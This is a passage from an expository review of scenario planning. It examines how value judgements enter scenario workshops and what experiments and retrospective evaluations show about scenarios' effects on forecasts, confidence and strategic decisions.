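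Recruitment was one of those places. When some invitees declined, the researchers turned to their professional networks. The participants were mostly officials, other researchers, professionals such as vets, and representatives of organisations. The researchers recruited one person from the retail trade for the sheep workshop and none for the cattle workshop, where people complained that there were too few farmers.

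The researchers had also prepared a list of drivers in advance, but participants added several. At the sheep workshop, participants proposed climate change as one of the axes, and the researchers refused because it had "the wrong properties to be an effective axis". Climate change stayed in the scenarios as a driver, but it was not used to distinguish one scenario from another.

The refusal may have been justified. Somebody who expects the climate to warm by 2040 regardless would treat warming as predetermined, which makes it useless as an axis. But the participants may have meant that climate change deserved the most attention, whether or not it was uncertain, and the method had no way to record that view. The researchers could therefore apply a technical rule about axes in good faith and, in doing so, settle a question about priorities.

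The same rule could exclude noise as an axis of the parcel company's grid. Residents' complaints about noise influence flight rules, so noise and flight rules are not independent. A facilitator could therefore reject the residents' choice of axes without disputing that noise matters.

The workshops also produced recommendations. Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This allowed them to depart from their employers' positions, but it also hid their interests from readers. One group proposed an international laboratory in Scotland for research on livestock disease. The group included researchers, and because of the rule, readers cannot tell from the report how hard they pushed for it. Another group wanted schools to make epidemiology a core subject, but no one from the education system was there to raise objections.

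Duckett and colleagues assessed their own exercise, so they knew it well but were not independent. Their account is more convincing than most self-assessments because it includes unflattering details. On the favourable side, participants' feedback suggested that they had learned from each other, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the stories.

### Shared assumptions and outside power

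Inviting more people helps less if they all bring the same picture of the future. Researchers use the term "societal imaginaries" for visions of the future that a society shares and its institutions keep stable. In *Breaking out of conventions*, Rutting, Vervoort and colleagues (2024) listed relevant imaginaries and looked for them in seven sets of scenarios about farming, food security and climate change in the Global South. Neoliberal and sustainable-development visions dominated, while visions from the Global South itself and regional views of the problems ahead were scarce.

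Rutting and colleagues conclude that the seven sets of scenarios criticised neoliberal mechanisms and global development effectively, but left little room for alternatives from the regions they described. This finding depends on how the researchers divided up the imaginaries, which is itself a case of categorization, and a different list might have produced a different ranking. The study also doesn't show how the scenarios came to contain what they do.

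The parcel company's grid has a similar gap. In all four stories, the future is judged by how many parcels travel by drone. None describes a city whose residents buy less, collect their parcels on foot, or own the drones jointly, because nobody proposed these futures.

Cairns and Wright are more concerned with what happens after a workshop ends. Participants may agree on a future they want, but a more powerful organisation may then block it, perhaps while supporting it in public. Cairns and Wright therefore want teams to ask who gains and who loses in every scenario, and "by which mechanisms of power". The question comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, who followed a Danish town-planning project for more than a decade and found that decisions presented as rational owed much to power.

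They also recommend sorting the people concerned by power and interest. "Players" have both. "Subjects" care about the outcome but can do little about it, like most residents under a flight path. "Context setters" have power but no present interest. For example, an airport might ignore parcel drones for years, then stop them within a week when a route crosses its runway approach. A team that interviewed only people who already cared about drones would leave the airport out.

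Cairns and Wright's main evidence that scenario projects seldom change much comes from a review of 23 participatory projects carried out between 2003 and 2014. The reviewers found evidence in only two projects of impacts more than a year after completion. In the other 21, powerful outsiders may have blocked change, the exercises may have been too weak to change anything, or nobody may have gone back to look. Cairns and Wright found no studies that followed a project for long enough to distinguish between these explanations.

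### Unavoidable, hidden or harmful

The claims that value judgements are unavoidable, that teams hide them, and that they do harm are easily conflated, and each needs its own evidence.

Value judgments are unavoidable because the board will read stories about only four of the 32 combinations. To keep the important ones, somebody has to decide who they should be important to. Drawing four at random would still involve value judgments, because people would have chosen which drivers to list, and because a random draw treats a fatal crash as no more worth reading about than a small fall in orders.

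This conclusion is sound but doesn't justify much alarm. A bus map leaves out nearly every street without misleading passengers. If valuation includes every kind of selection, the term also covers decisions that have little to do with anyone's interests. When an engineer rejects a scene because the device would need more energy than any battery can hold, the objection is right or wrong regardless of who gains from it. Doganova and colleagues ask how the study of valuation relates to criticism of it. The two are separate here, because showing that people produced a ranking doesn't show that the ranking is bad.

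Whether a judgement is hidden depends on the reader. The parcel company's board knows that the company's strategy team wrote the stories for its own purposes, so the title *Grounded* does not mislead the board. If the company sends the same pages to the city council as a neutral account of the future of delivery, the company's point of view becomes hidden. In Scotland, a reader who saw only the finished stories could hardly have guessed that participants had wanted climate change as an axis. Outsiders know this because the researchers chose to publish it.

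The claim of harm has the least support. Establishing it would require evidence that leaving something out of a set of scenarios led to a worse decision or a loss for a particular group. Neither the Scottish study nor the study of imaginaries attempted to show this. Some valuation is also plainly useful. A company should give extra attention to futures that could bankrupt it, even if most people would find them dull.

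Duckett and colleagues suggest that exercises which feed into public policy need stricter scrutiny than corporate ones, because they influence decisions made on behalf of everyone. This distinction is reasonable, but it can be hard to apply, as in the case of the drone depots. The company would pay for the scenarios and use them in private, but thousands of people who are not its customers would hear the drones.

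### What formal methods do with value judgements

In cross-impact balance analysis, software keeps the scenarios that the scores support, so nobody can save a favourite by arguing for it. This is an advantage over a workshop, where a senior manager can talk the group out of an unwelcome future. However, human judgement still shapes the result, because people choose the drivers and supply the scores. The method also favours stable futures, so it may leave out a short, chaotic period, even one that would hurt many people.

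Numbers can nevertheless make a value judgement easier to see. Cairns, Wright and other colleagues had earlier developed the "critical scenario method", which examines how each scenario would affect everyone with a stake in it. They later added a numerical analysis of how well each strategic option serves each group. A simplified version for the depots, with invented scores out of 10, might look like this:

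| Option | Value to the company | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|
| Three depots | 8 | 2 |
| One leased site | 5 | 7 |

Suppose the company's interests get a weight of w and the residents' interests get the rest, 1 - w. The three depots are then worth 8w + 2(1 - w) = 2 + 6w, and the lease is worth 5w + 7(1 - w) = 7 - 2w. The depots score higher only if 2 + 6w > 7 - 2w, so w must exceed 5/8, or 62.5%. In an ordinary discussion, someone could recommend the depots without mentioning the residents, but anyone who recommends them on these scores has to defend giving the company's interests more than 62.5% of the weight.

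The table also hides other judgements. The residents' score of 2 for the depots might be the average of a 0 from a night-shift nurse and a 4 from a keen online shopper. Under the formula, enough profit can make up for any amount of lost sleep. Some people would reject that exchange however large the profit, and the team could respect their view by ruling out every option that scores below 3 for any group. This would exclude the three depots whatever the weights. The choice of 3 is another value judgement, but critics can see it and dispute it.

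Formal methods differ in how much they leave open to inspection. A critic can easily go through the pairs of values that the Norwegian defence researchers excluded. A matrix of 810 influence scores is equally open in principle, but few readers will check it. Anyone who reads the rules of Polyscene, the planning program, can object that its relevance rule considers only the organisation's own concerns. But the people who receive the finished stories never see the ones the program deleted because they changed only the lives of people outside the organisation.

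### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to make the value choices explicit, which takes an afternoon and doesn't commit anyone to a conclusion. A team can give each scenario two titles from opposing points of view, or add a paragraph on who gains and who loses. For *Grounded*, the team would write that residents sleep better and the company's investors lose money.

Involving more people takes more work. At the end of their first workshops, Duckett and colleagues asked participants whose views were missing, and learned that the cattle workshop needed more farmers. They also discussed taking the exercise to agricultural shows and schools. But people who regularly attend meetings for work tend to be more confident in workshops than consumers or shopkeepers, so an invitation alone does not give everyone an equal say. Adding more groups can also make agreement harder. Cairns and Wright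 cite a warning that public agencies may have such different aims that they can't agree on what the axes of a scenario grid mean.

When some groups cannot attend, Cairns and Wright suggest that others play their roles. They rely on experiments by Green and Armstrong, who asked students to predict the outcomes of real conflicts, such as a pay dispute with nurses. Students who only thought about each side's position did no better than guessing, while the decisions of students who acted out the negotiations matched the real outcomes up to 90% of the time. These results suggest that role-play can help predict what a group will do in a dispute, but they don't show that a logistics manager who plays a resident for an hour will know what residents value. The absent residents would also have no chance to correct the portrayal.

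Publishing the assumptions would let outsiders make such corrections. Duckett and colleagues recommend recording the constraints on an exercise, including the time given to each activity and where facilitators intervened. This conflicts with the anonymity some participants need before they will speak. A team could withhold names but publish the kinds of organisation represented at each table. In the Scottish case, readers would then know that researchers sat at the table that proposed a research laboratory, but not who argued for it.

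The objection to reflexivity is that it takes time and has little measured benefit. The Scottish workshops took two days for each industry, several weeks apart, and the facilitators were already steering the choice of axes partly to finish on time. Discussing its own assumptions leaves a team less time for subjects such as batteries or flight rules. Cairns and Wright acknowledge that there is "no empirical evidence" that the critical scenario method works in practice. Rutting and colleagues argue that a more representative mix of imaginaries would lead to more transformational policies, but they analysed scenario texts, not the policies that followed.

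The objection applies more strongly to a second round of workshops than to a one-page record of the sources, the rejected drivers and the people who chose the axes. The workshops would take weeks, and a client could fairly ask what it would gain from them. The record takes almost no effort and helps anyone who later wants to challenge the scenarios, even if it doesn't improve the stories.

Researchers could find out by giving the same question to a few dozen teams. Half would also answer questions about who gains, who loses and who is missing. The other half would get the same amount of extra time to work as usual, because otherwise any improvement might come from working longer. People from the affected groups would then look for serious consequences missing from the stories, without knowing which team wrote which story.

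## What experiments show about scenarios and judgement

More balanced scenarios are worth the extra effort only if they help the people who read them. Researchers have looked for benefits by measuring how confident people are, what ranges or probabilities they give, which options they choose, and whether a change of wording sways them. A few have also tried to measure how the whole organisation performs afterwards.

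These measures can change independently. After reading the four drone stories, one manager at the parcel company might doubt the sales forecast but still vote for the three depots, while another might switch to the lease and feel more certain than before. Lower confidence is an improvement only in someone who was overconfident.

In *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, Balarezo and Nielsen (2017) reviewed 137 articles and described the hoped-for effects as a sequence in which people first think differently, then make better decisions, and finally the organisation performs better. They judged the evidence for benefits to individuals and organisations insufficient, and potentially unreliable because it relies on practitioners' accounts of their own projects.

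### Why good results prove little

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* gives a typical success story. Senior managers at the delivery company UPS considered four scenarios, and one of them, a deregulated global market called "Brave New World", convinced them to invest in retail locations. The scenario may have had this effect, but as with Shell, nobody can compare the company with one that went without scenarios. The managers may already have wanted the retail locations and used the scenario to justify them.

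Luck makes the effect even harder to detect. Suppose a scenario exercise raises a company's chance of making the right decision from 50% to 60%, which would be a large improvement. Suppose also that right decisions turn out well 70% of the time and wrong ones 40%. The share of companies that do well then rises only from 55% to 58%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need more than 4,000 companies that used scenarios and the same number that did not.

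Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis reported in 2001 that companies using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. However, stronger companies may simply be more likely to take up scenario planning, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014). They add that companies seldom publicise how they make strategy, and that practitioners' methods differ too much for easy comparison. They therefore tested whether scenarios change experts' judgement at all.

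### Freight experts and thirty-year investments

Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops at American transport planning agencies, which wanted advice on investments in highways, railway lines, ports and other facilities for the next 30 years. The participants, invited for their knowledge of the region's freight, included chief executives of haulage firms, transport managers from large companies and government planners. The agencies told them that their answers would inform real plans.

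The research team had already written four scenarios with the two-axis method. A few days before the workshop, each expert filled in a questionnaire on whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The team then assigned the experts to scenarios at random, while balancing the types of organisation in each group, and sent each expert a brochure describing one scenario.

On the day, the experts watched a video about their scenario and discussed it in groups of about 10 to 15. Each divided 100 points among the investments, using poker chips, and vetoed between one and three as wasteful in that future. They then answered the questionnaire again. After lunch everyone watched the videos of all the scenarios, and each group explained its votes. The experts looked for investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none, then filled in the questionnaire a third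 time.

The first two workshops tested whether seeing several scenarios changes confidence:

| Workshop | Judgements compared | Changed by the end | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study I: a state transport department, 16 investments | 343 | 189 (55.1%) | No significant shift (p = 0.13) |
| Study II: an ocean port, 15 investments | 285 | 198 (69.5%) | Average of 0.811 before and 0.814 after |

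A p-value of 0.13 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time. Researchers usually want less than 5%. A judgement counted as changed if the expert changed either the recommendation or their confidence in it. Many experts therefore became surer about some investments and less sure about others, and the changes roughly cancelled out.

The advice also shifted in a way that the stable averages do not show. In Study I, recommendations in favour of an investment fell from 274 to 249, and recommendations against rose from 69 to 94.

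The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from every expert. This makes the high rates of change hard to interpret, since people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. A finer scale records more of these differences. Study I used four levels of confidence and Study II used seven, which may explain some of the gap between 55.1% and 69.5%.

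### The pull of a single story

Before lunch, when each expert had studied only one scenario, changes in judgement tended to match the group's votes on which investments were useful in that scenario. Random changes of mind would not explain this pattern. In Study II, 288 of 404 judgements changed at this stage, and 47.2% of the changes favoured the investment. That share was 62.9% (39 of 62) for investments the expert's group had voted useful and 31.4% (22 of 70) for those it had voted wasteful.

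The questionnaire asked about the next 30 years, not about the scenario in the brochure. The team had assigned the scenarios at random, so the experts had no evidence that theirs was more likely than the others. Their advice still shifted towards whatever suited it. This is good evidence that scenario exercises can influence experienced people, but that influence is worrying if an organisation circulates only one scenario. The shift may also have come partly from the discussion, because the same colleagues who argued about an investment also voted on whether to class it as useful or wasteful.

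The most confident experts changed their judgements least often. In Study I, 36.3% of the judgements that began at the highest level of confidence changed after a single scenario, while about seven in ten of the others did. In Study II, the figure was 36.5% for experts who began certain, against 71.3% for all judgements. Phadnis and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference may be an artefact. Someone who is already certain that a port needs a new rail link can't become more favourable after reading a scenario that supports it. But the difference could also mean that scenarios have least effect on the people whose overconfidence they are supposed to correct.

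### A move towards flexibility

Study III, at a federal transport agency, measured choices. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts picked one of four ways to invest, ranging from building specific projects to setting aside money for that type of infrastructure and deciding later:

| Option | Before | After all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build specific projects (least flexible) | 229 (65.2%) | 176 (50.1%) |
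| 2. | 53 (15.1%) | 54 (15.4%) |
| 3. | 43 (12.3%) | 81 (23.1%) |
| 4. Set aside funds (most flexible) | 26 (7.4%) | 40 (11.4%) |

The changes for options 1 and 3 were statistically significant, but the rise for option 4 just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.056). This result matters most for the parcel company because it resembles a move from three depots to a lease with a break clause. It also fits the method's aim of a robust strategy.

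There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The questionnaire pointed out which options were more flexible, and experts who had spent a day discussing uncertainty could easily guess which answer the exercise favoured. The statistical test overstates the strength of the result because it treated the 351 judgements as independent, although they came from only 27 people. Flexibility also costs money, and nobody has shown that the flexible options were better. Half the recommendations still went to the least flexible option, perhaps because American infrastructure was in such poor condition that the experts wanted building to start regardless of future conditions.

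### Experiments with students

Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on scenarios and managerial judgement, all with students. The best known is in Schoemaker's 1993 paper, *Multiple scenario development*. MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share, and around each forecast they gave a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. After working with scenarios they gave wider ranges, which suggests they had become less sure of their forecasts.

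Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) reached a seemingly opposite result in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*. They gave 186 participants one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked them to forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario raised people's confidence in their forecasts. Two conflicting scenarios did not leave people less confident than one did, although a main argument for writing several scenarios is that they should reduce confidence.

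Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may disagree because the experiments were designed differently, since only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group and Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects. The two experiments also measured different things. Kuhn and Sniezek separated confidence ratings from uncertainty, which they measured by the ranges people gave, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect uncertainty. A person can give a wider range and feel surer of it, since a forecast that drones will carry between 2% and 25% of parcels is easier to defend than one of between 8% and 12%.

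Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested whether scenario planning reduces framing bias, the tendency to judge the same facts differently depending on their wording. A board shows this bias if it approves a depot described as having a 70% chance of making money but rejects the same depot when told it has a 30% chance of losing money. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, they randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario exercise, part of one, or a control group. Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, although the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

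The four studies have different strengths:

| Study | Participants | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | MBA students | Their own earlier answers | Wider ranges |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | 186 students | People who read no scenario | Higher confidence |
| Meissner and Wulf | 252 graduate students | A randomly assigned control group | Less framing bias |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Invited freight experts | Their own earlier answers | No overall change in confidence, more flexible choices |

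The studies by Kuhn and Sniezek and by Meissner and Wulf had control groups, which makes it easier to attribute the effect to scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues studied experts, so it is easier to believe that an effect would occur in practice. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) argue that random assignment alone could not make Meissner and Wulf's results apply to executives, because both the participants and the task differed from those in real strategy work. They make a similar complaint about Schoemaker's experiments, which included questions about topics such as Olympic medals.

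Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023), in *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, used a control group with both professionals and students. Of all the experiments, theirs has the task closest to choosing a technology. They asked 11 employees of a manufacturing company and 36 engineering students to choose between two product concepts that traded profit against environmental harm. Everyone had ten minutes and saw the same kinds of figures. The participants then chose between two more concepts, but this time only the group outside the control condition also saw how each concept would fare in two future scenarios. After each choice, participants rated how well they had decided.

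The group with scenarios did better relative to the control group on six of seven aspects of decision-making. The largest difference, in how far people considered uncertainty, was 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 4. None of the differences was statistically significant, and some arose only because the control group's ratings fell. Parolin and colleagues still conclude that scenarios had a positive impact, but that conclusion is too strong for a study of 47 participants. The scenario group read two scenarios for a few minutes, which is a much weaker treatment than a day-long workshop.

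### Why a detailed story seems likely

There is a well-known reason to expect scenarios to distort judgement. Suppose *Open sky* depends on three steps, each with a 70% chance: batteries improve, the regulator loosens the rules, and residents put up with the noise. If the steps are independent, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If one step makes another more likely, the chance is higher, but never higher than the chance of the least likely step.

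Each detail a writer adds to a scenario lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, but also makes the story easier to picture and believe. A reader who finds each step convincing may feel that the whole story is about 70% likely. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts.

Experience offers limited protection against the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who named it, asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although both events together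 cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

Splitting a possibility into parts causes a related error by making it seem more likely. A logistics manager might give drones a 30% chance of failing in the city by 2036. If asked about separate causes of failure instead, the same manager might give 15% each to strict rules, poor batteries and angry residents, and 10% to cheaper vans. If each figure covers only the cases where that cause is the main one, they add up to 55%, almost twice the original estimate.

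In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock reports this effect, called unpacking, among experts who worked through scenarios for Canada and Japan. The experts gave the separate branches such inflated probabilities that the totals for mutually exclusive futures exceeded 100%. Those with the most flexible style of thinking, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this because they could see how almost any branch might come about. This is awkward for scenario planning, which encourages that style of thinking.

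### Using one bias against another

Schoemaker thought that scenarios might help because of such errors. Most people estimate ranges that are too narrow, and a vivid story about an extreme outcome makes that outcome seem likelier than it should. Readers then widen their range to include it, so the conjunction fallacy offsets their overconfidence.

This could work, but the two errors need not be the same size. If a manager's 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time, wider ranges would help, but ranges so wide that they always contain it would be useless for deciding how many drones to buy. To find out whether scenarios widen ranges by the right amount, researchers must compare the ranges with what later happens, not just measure how much their width changed.

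Thinking about every possible outcome does not reliably make people more modest. Hu and Simmons (2019) ran ten studies in which participants predicted sports results or other people's preferences. Some also stated how likely each possible outcome was, which earlier research had suggested would reduce overconfidence. It usually increased overconfidence instead, apparently by reinforcing what people already believed. These exercises had no storylines, and a good scenario may explain better than a list of probabilities how an unexpected outcome could arise, but the finding still weakens the assumption that considering alternatives is enough to reduce overconfidence.

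### When "scenarios are not forecasts" is a good reply

Practitioners often respond that scenarios are not probability estimates, so errors about probability do not matter. This is true when a team uses a scenario only to look for weaknesses. For example, a hospital that rehearses a power cut may discover that its generator has no fuel, which is useful to know even if nobody has estimated the chance of a power cut.

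It fails once protection costs money. Suppose a break clause in the depot lease costs the parcel company £200,000 and would save it £2 million if *Grounded* came true. Judged by average cost, the clause is worth buying only if the chance of *Grounded* is above 10%. A board that buys it has made a judgement about probability, even if nobody wrote down a number. If the true chance is 5% but a gripping story makes it feel like 20%, the board would pay £200,000 for protection worth £100,000 on average.

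The reply also fails when probability affects which scenarios are chosen. *Scenario planning*, an article on the forum LessWrong, notes that some guidelines recommend scenarios of roughly equal probability. Three scenarios with probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40% would be acceptable, but 1%, 10% and 89% would not. Following this rule requires estimating the probabilities first.

A more basic difficulty is that people may not distinguish "plausible" from "probable" as the method requires. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this with 264 graduates recruited online. Participants studied diagrams of the forces behind COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the UK, saw the current figure for each, then gave a high and a low value for a later month. The researchers asked some for "probable" values, some for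 "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones.

The median house price at the time was £264,244. The average gap between the high and low estimates was:

| Wording | Simple diagram | Complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 |
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 |

"Surprising" produced significantly wider ranges than "plausible" or "probable" for both house prices and deaths. The difference between "plausible" and "probable" was small and inconsistent. It was significant in a one-sided test for house prices (p = 0.039) but not for deaths (p = 0.102). A follow-up questionnaire also suggested that participants understood the two words similarly. More complex diagrams, which show more causes and so more ways for things to go wrong, made no significant difference.

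This undermines the common defence of scenario work that asking for plausible futures frees people from thinking about the likely ones. It also suggests a simple change, asking for surprising values when setting the extremes of a driver. But the participants were not experts and worked alone for about 20 minutes on a single step of the method, and the main measure was the width of their ranges. A few people in the "surprising" group gave enormous figures for COVID-19 deaths, which pulled up the average. Wider ranges include more surprises but also more outcomes that a company would waste money preparing for.

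Readers can misjudge scenarios even when they ignore probability and ask only what would follow if a story came true. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock index on the assumption that a best-case or worst-case scenario held. Seeing the opposite scenario changed people's forecasts, even though sales in the worst case do not depend on whether the forecaster has also read about the best case. The parcel company's estimate of its losses in *Grounded* could therefore depend on whether the managers had just read *Open sky*.

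### Getting people to change course

A change in judgement helps only if people act on it, and past success can stop them from doing so. *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) studied this in a multi-round business game in which players had to switch strategies to win. Players who first imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise worked less well for players who had done very well with the old strategy.

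This is some of the best evidence that scenarios can improve decisions, because the game had a right answer and the researchers could see who found it. But the game always rewarded a change of strategy, so the results can't show whether scenarios help people recognise when to change or only make them more willing to change. That willingness would be harmful in a market where the old strategy still worked.

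Gerard Hodgkinson had met stronger resistance in a real company. *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team* (2002), which he wrote with George Wright, describes a scenario project that failed to move the executives it was meant to help. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (2008), by Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, compares that project with a successful one and describes three ways in which managers cope with an unwelcome strategic dilemma: they bolster the failing strategy, put off the decision, or pass responsibility to somebody else. At the parcel company, for example, the executives might commission a report on the strengths of drones, postpone the vote on the depots until the next battery test, or declare that the regulator has to move first.

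On this account, scenarios can make matters worse for a team under stress. A convincing story about failure increases the pressure the managers are trying to avoid, and they may respond by defending the old plan harder. Wright and colleagues think interviews before a workshop can help show whether an organisation is ready for one. The idea is useful, but it comes from comparing two projects whose outcomes were already known. A fair test would use the interviews to predict, before projects begin, which ones will fail.

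*Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* argues that the field needs more reports of this kind. Accounts of success appeal to advocates but give little idea of when the method stops working or why it works. Consultants have obvious reasons not to publish their failures, so the literature probably makes scenario planning look more dependable than it is.

Researchers have also asked whether participants see any change in their organisation. Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, ran full scenario projects in four companies, each lasting about four months. At the beginning and end, 42 participants rated their company's agility, its ability to notice changes and respond to them quickly. The ratings covered four areas:

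| Area | Average change on a scale of 0 to 6 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Strategizing | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Perceiving | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Testing | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Implementing | 0.11 | 0.33 |

None of these changes is significant. The sample was slightly smaller than the planned 45 people, but the estimates are precise enough to make an average change of much more than a third of a point unlikely. It is harder to draw conclusions about agility itself, because the second survey took place at the end of the last workshop, before anybody had had time to act on the scenarios. A good exercise might even lower the ratings by showing managers how slowly their company would react to a shock. There was also no comparison group to show how the ratings would have changed over those four months without the workshops.

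### The dispute over experiments

Some scholars doubt that experiments can settle such questions. In 1977 the management theorist Henry Mintzberg objected that a laboratory removes the complexity that shapes how organisations make strategy. His objection applies especially to scenario planning, where any benefit may come from weeks of conversation among people who know each other. An experiment that gives strangers a diagram and 20 minutes could find no effect even if the full exercise works well.

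In their 2023 article, Derbyshire and colleagues accept that the world is complex but reject the conclusion drawn from this. They argue that doctors may expect a drug and social support to work best together and still test each separately. They also think experiments and case studies complement each other, because experiments can show what changes and case studies can show how. Their example is research by Audia and colleagues on companies that persist with old strategies. The researchers first studied company records, then gave two randomly chosen groups the same decision with different data about past performance. The experiment confirmed that earlier success made people slower to change.

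An ideal trial of scenario planning would randomly select managers from the population of interest and randomly assign them to use scenarios or not. Derbyshire and colleagues think that no experiment has met this standard, and that perhaps none could. Managers in one company talk to each other, so the scenarios would soon reach the control group. As a fallback, the researchers propose repeating the same full exercise in one real company after another and looking for effects that recur. They would measure these effects in individuals, because they think a company changes its strategy only if its people first change their minds. Hodgkinson and Wright's failed project shows the limit of this approach, because managers who privately accept a warning may still avoid acting on it as a team.

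The sides also disagree about what a failed replication proves. Derbyshire and colleagues say that repeated experiments on scenarios will rarely give identical results, because the groups, companies and methods differ. Taken too far, this argument would let defenders of the method dismiss any unwelcome finding by blaming the setting. Derbyshire's group responds that a genuine effect should appear more often than not.

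They apply this test to Schoemaker's theory that scenarios work through the conjunction fallacy, and count the freight workshops as evidence against it. The workshops are weak evidence on this point because Phadnis and colleagues asked how sure experts were of a recommendation, and did not ask for ranges or for the probability of a chain of events. Schoemaker (2023) responded to the article in *Exploring scenario planning through controlled experimentation*, and Derbyshire et al. (2023) agreed in their reply that the 1993 experiments had not tested the theory directly either. More relevant evidence comes from an experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues, which was similar to Schoemaker's but failed to reproduce the original findings.

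## Where scenarios have been used and how they fared

Experiments follow people for a day or at most a few months, while many scenarios look ten to thirty years ahead. Companies and governments have used scenarios for so long that many of the periods they covered have now passed. In principle, anyone could compare an old report with what happened, but reviewers have found few people who did.

### Fifty-two evaluations

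The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) collected 52 studies that assess scenario work rather than explain how to do it. In it, Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation and three colleagues at RAND Europe concluded that there was "little compelling evidence" for the large claims that advocates make.

Only one of the 52 studies, a 2001 paper by Phelps and colleagues on two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, measured how organisations performed. The reviewers found no study that tested the promise of robust strategies, which would mean going back to organisations that had adopted one and checking whether it had held up.

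The evidence has not improved much since. Frith and Tapinos (2020) argue in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* that most writers on scenario planning call it effective but rarely offer robust evidence of how its recommended features work.

The 52 studies are more informative about whether people use the scenarios. People were more likely to use scenarios they had helped to write, especially if they took part at the beginning and end of the project. Most of the reported benefits, such as greater awareness and reconsidering old policy assumptions, came from taking part rather than from the published document. For example, managers and local stakeholders who attended a southern California water agency's workshops on climate change came to understand the problem better and changed their views on how to respond.

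The obstacles were mostly institutional. A parcel company that commissions scenarios has only one board to convince, whereas a government's scenarios for flooding might concern the ministries of environment, housing, farming and finance, each with its own aims and budget. The European Environment Agency points out that such exercises often have no single client, and that long-term thinking cannot fix an organisation driven by short-term concerns.

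Researchers who observed a project using the two-axis method at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research found three contradictory interpretations of its axes. The team carried on without resolving the disagreement and produced several publications that treated the axes differently. Agreement on the axes may therefore be less necessary than the textbooks suggest, at least for finishing a project. But a reader comparing two of the publications could have wrongly assumed that an axis meant the same thing in both.

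Public bodies may also need probabilities more than companies do. One of the reviewed studies compared four exercises on global environmental change. It concluded that probabilities are useful when the scenarios differ in a few quantities and have many diverse users. A coastal engineer who downloads a sea-level scenario, for example, can't ask its writers how seriously to take it. The study found probabilities less useful when the scenarios are rich stories for a small group that the writers know.

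The European Environment Agency passes on proposals to get governments to act on scenarios by creating dedicated research centres and watchdogs that report how officials respond to long-range forecasts. It also recommends "scenario discovery", in which a computer runs a model many times under different assumptions to find the conditions that make a plan fail. Lempert helped develop this method, and the review found no after-the-fact test of it either.

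### The surprises that scenarios left out

In 1999 a US commission examined 20 earlier scenario studies of national security. All of them tended to extrapolate current concerns and rarely considered other possibilities that could produce startling results, although advocates often say that scenarios prepare people for surprises. The commission itself warned of terrorist attacks on the scale of those of September 2001.

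Another comparison found that 11 of 22 scenario exercises included a discontinuity, meaning a sharp break with existing trends. Ten of these 11 came from an intuitive process, and none of the exercises built on computer models included a discontinuity. This fits the criticism that formal methods favour stable worlds. However, the comparison does not show whether any of the imagined discontinuities happened.

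The two-axis method can exclude surprises too, because a writer who has fixed the logic of a corner tends to reject anything that seems to contradict it. In the parcel company's *Grounded*, strict flight rules prevent drones from making most deliveries. The team might find it inconsistent for those rules to produce a thriving illegal delivery trade, although prohibition has had that effect with other goods. The European Environment Agency suggests building scenarios from individual trends and events instead, which makes such combinations easier to consider but takes longer.

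### Fifty years without a success

In 2009 the futurist Graham Molitor, after some 50 years in the field, could not recall a scenario exercise that had been worth the time and effort. He had seen them at large companies, business groups and government offices. *Questioning Scenarios* (Inayatullah, 2009) introduces the debate that followed in the *Journal of Futures Studies* and quotes Molitor's complaint that most scenarios reinforce what participants "already basically knew".

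Some of the replies nearly agreed with Molitor. Hayward and Morrow (2009), in *An Integral Approach to Scenarios*, accepted much of what Molitor said about scenarios as a rational discussion of specific coming changes. Burke (2009), in *From Strategic Foresight to Conversations about Alternative and Desired Futures*, largely agreed and extended Molitor's doubts to strategic planning in general.

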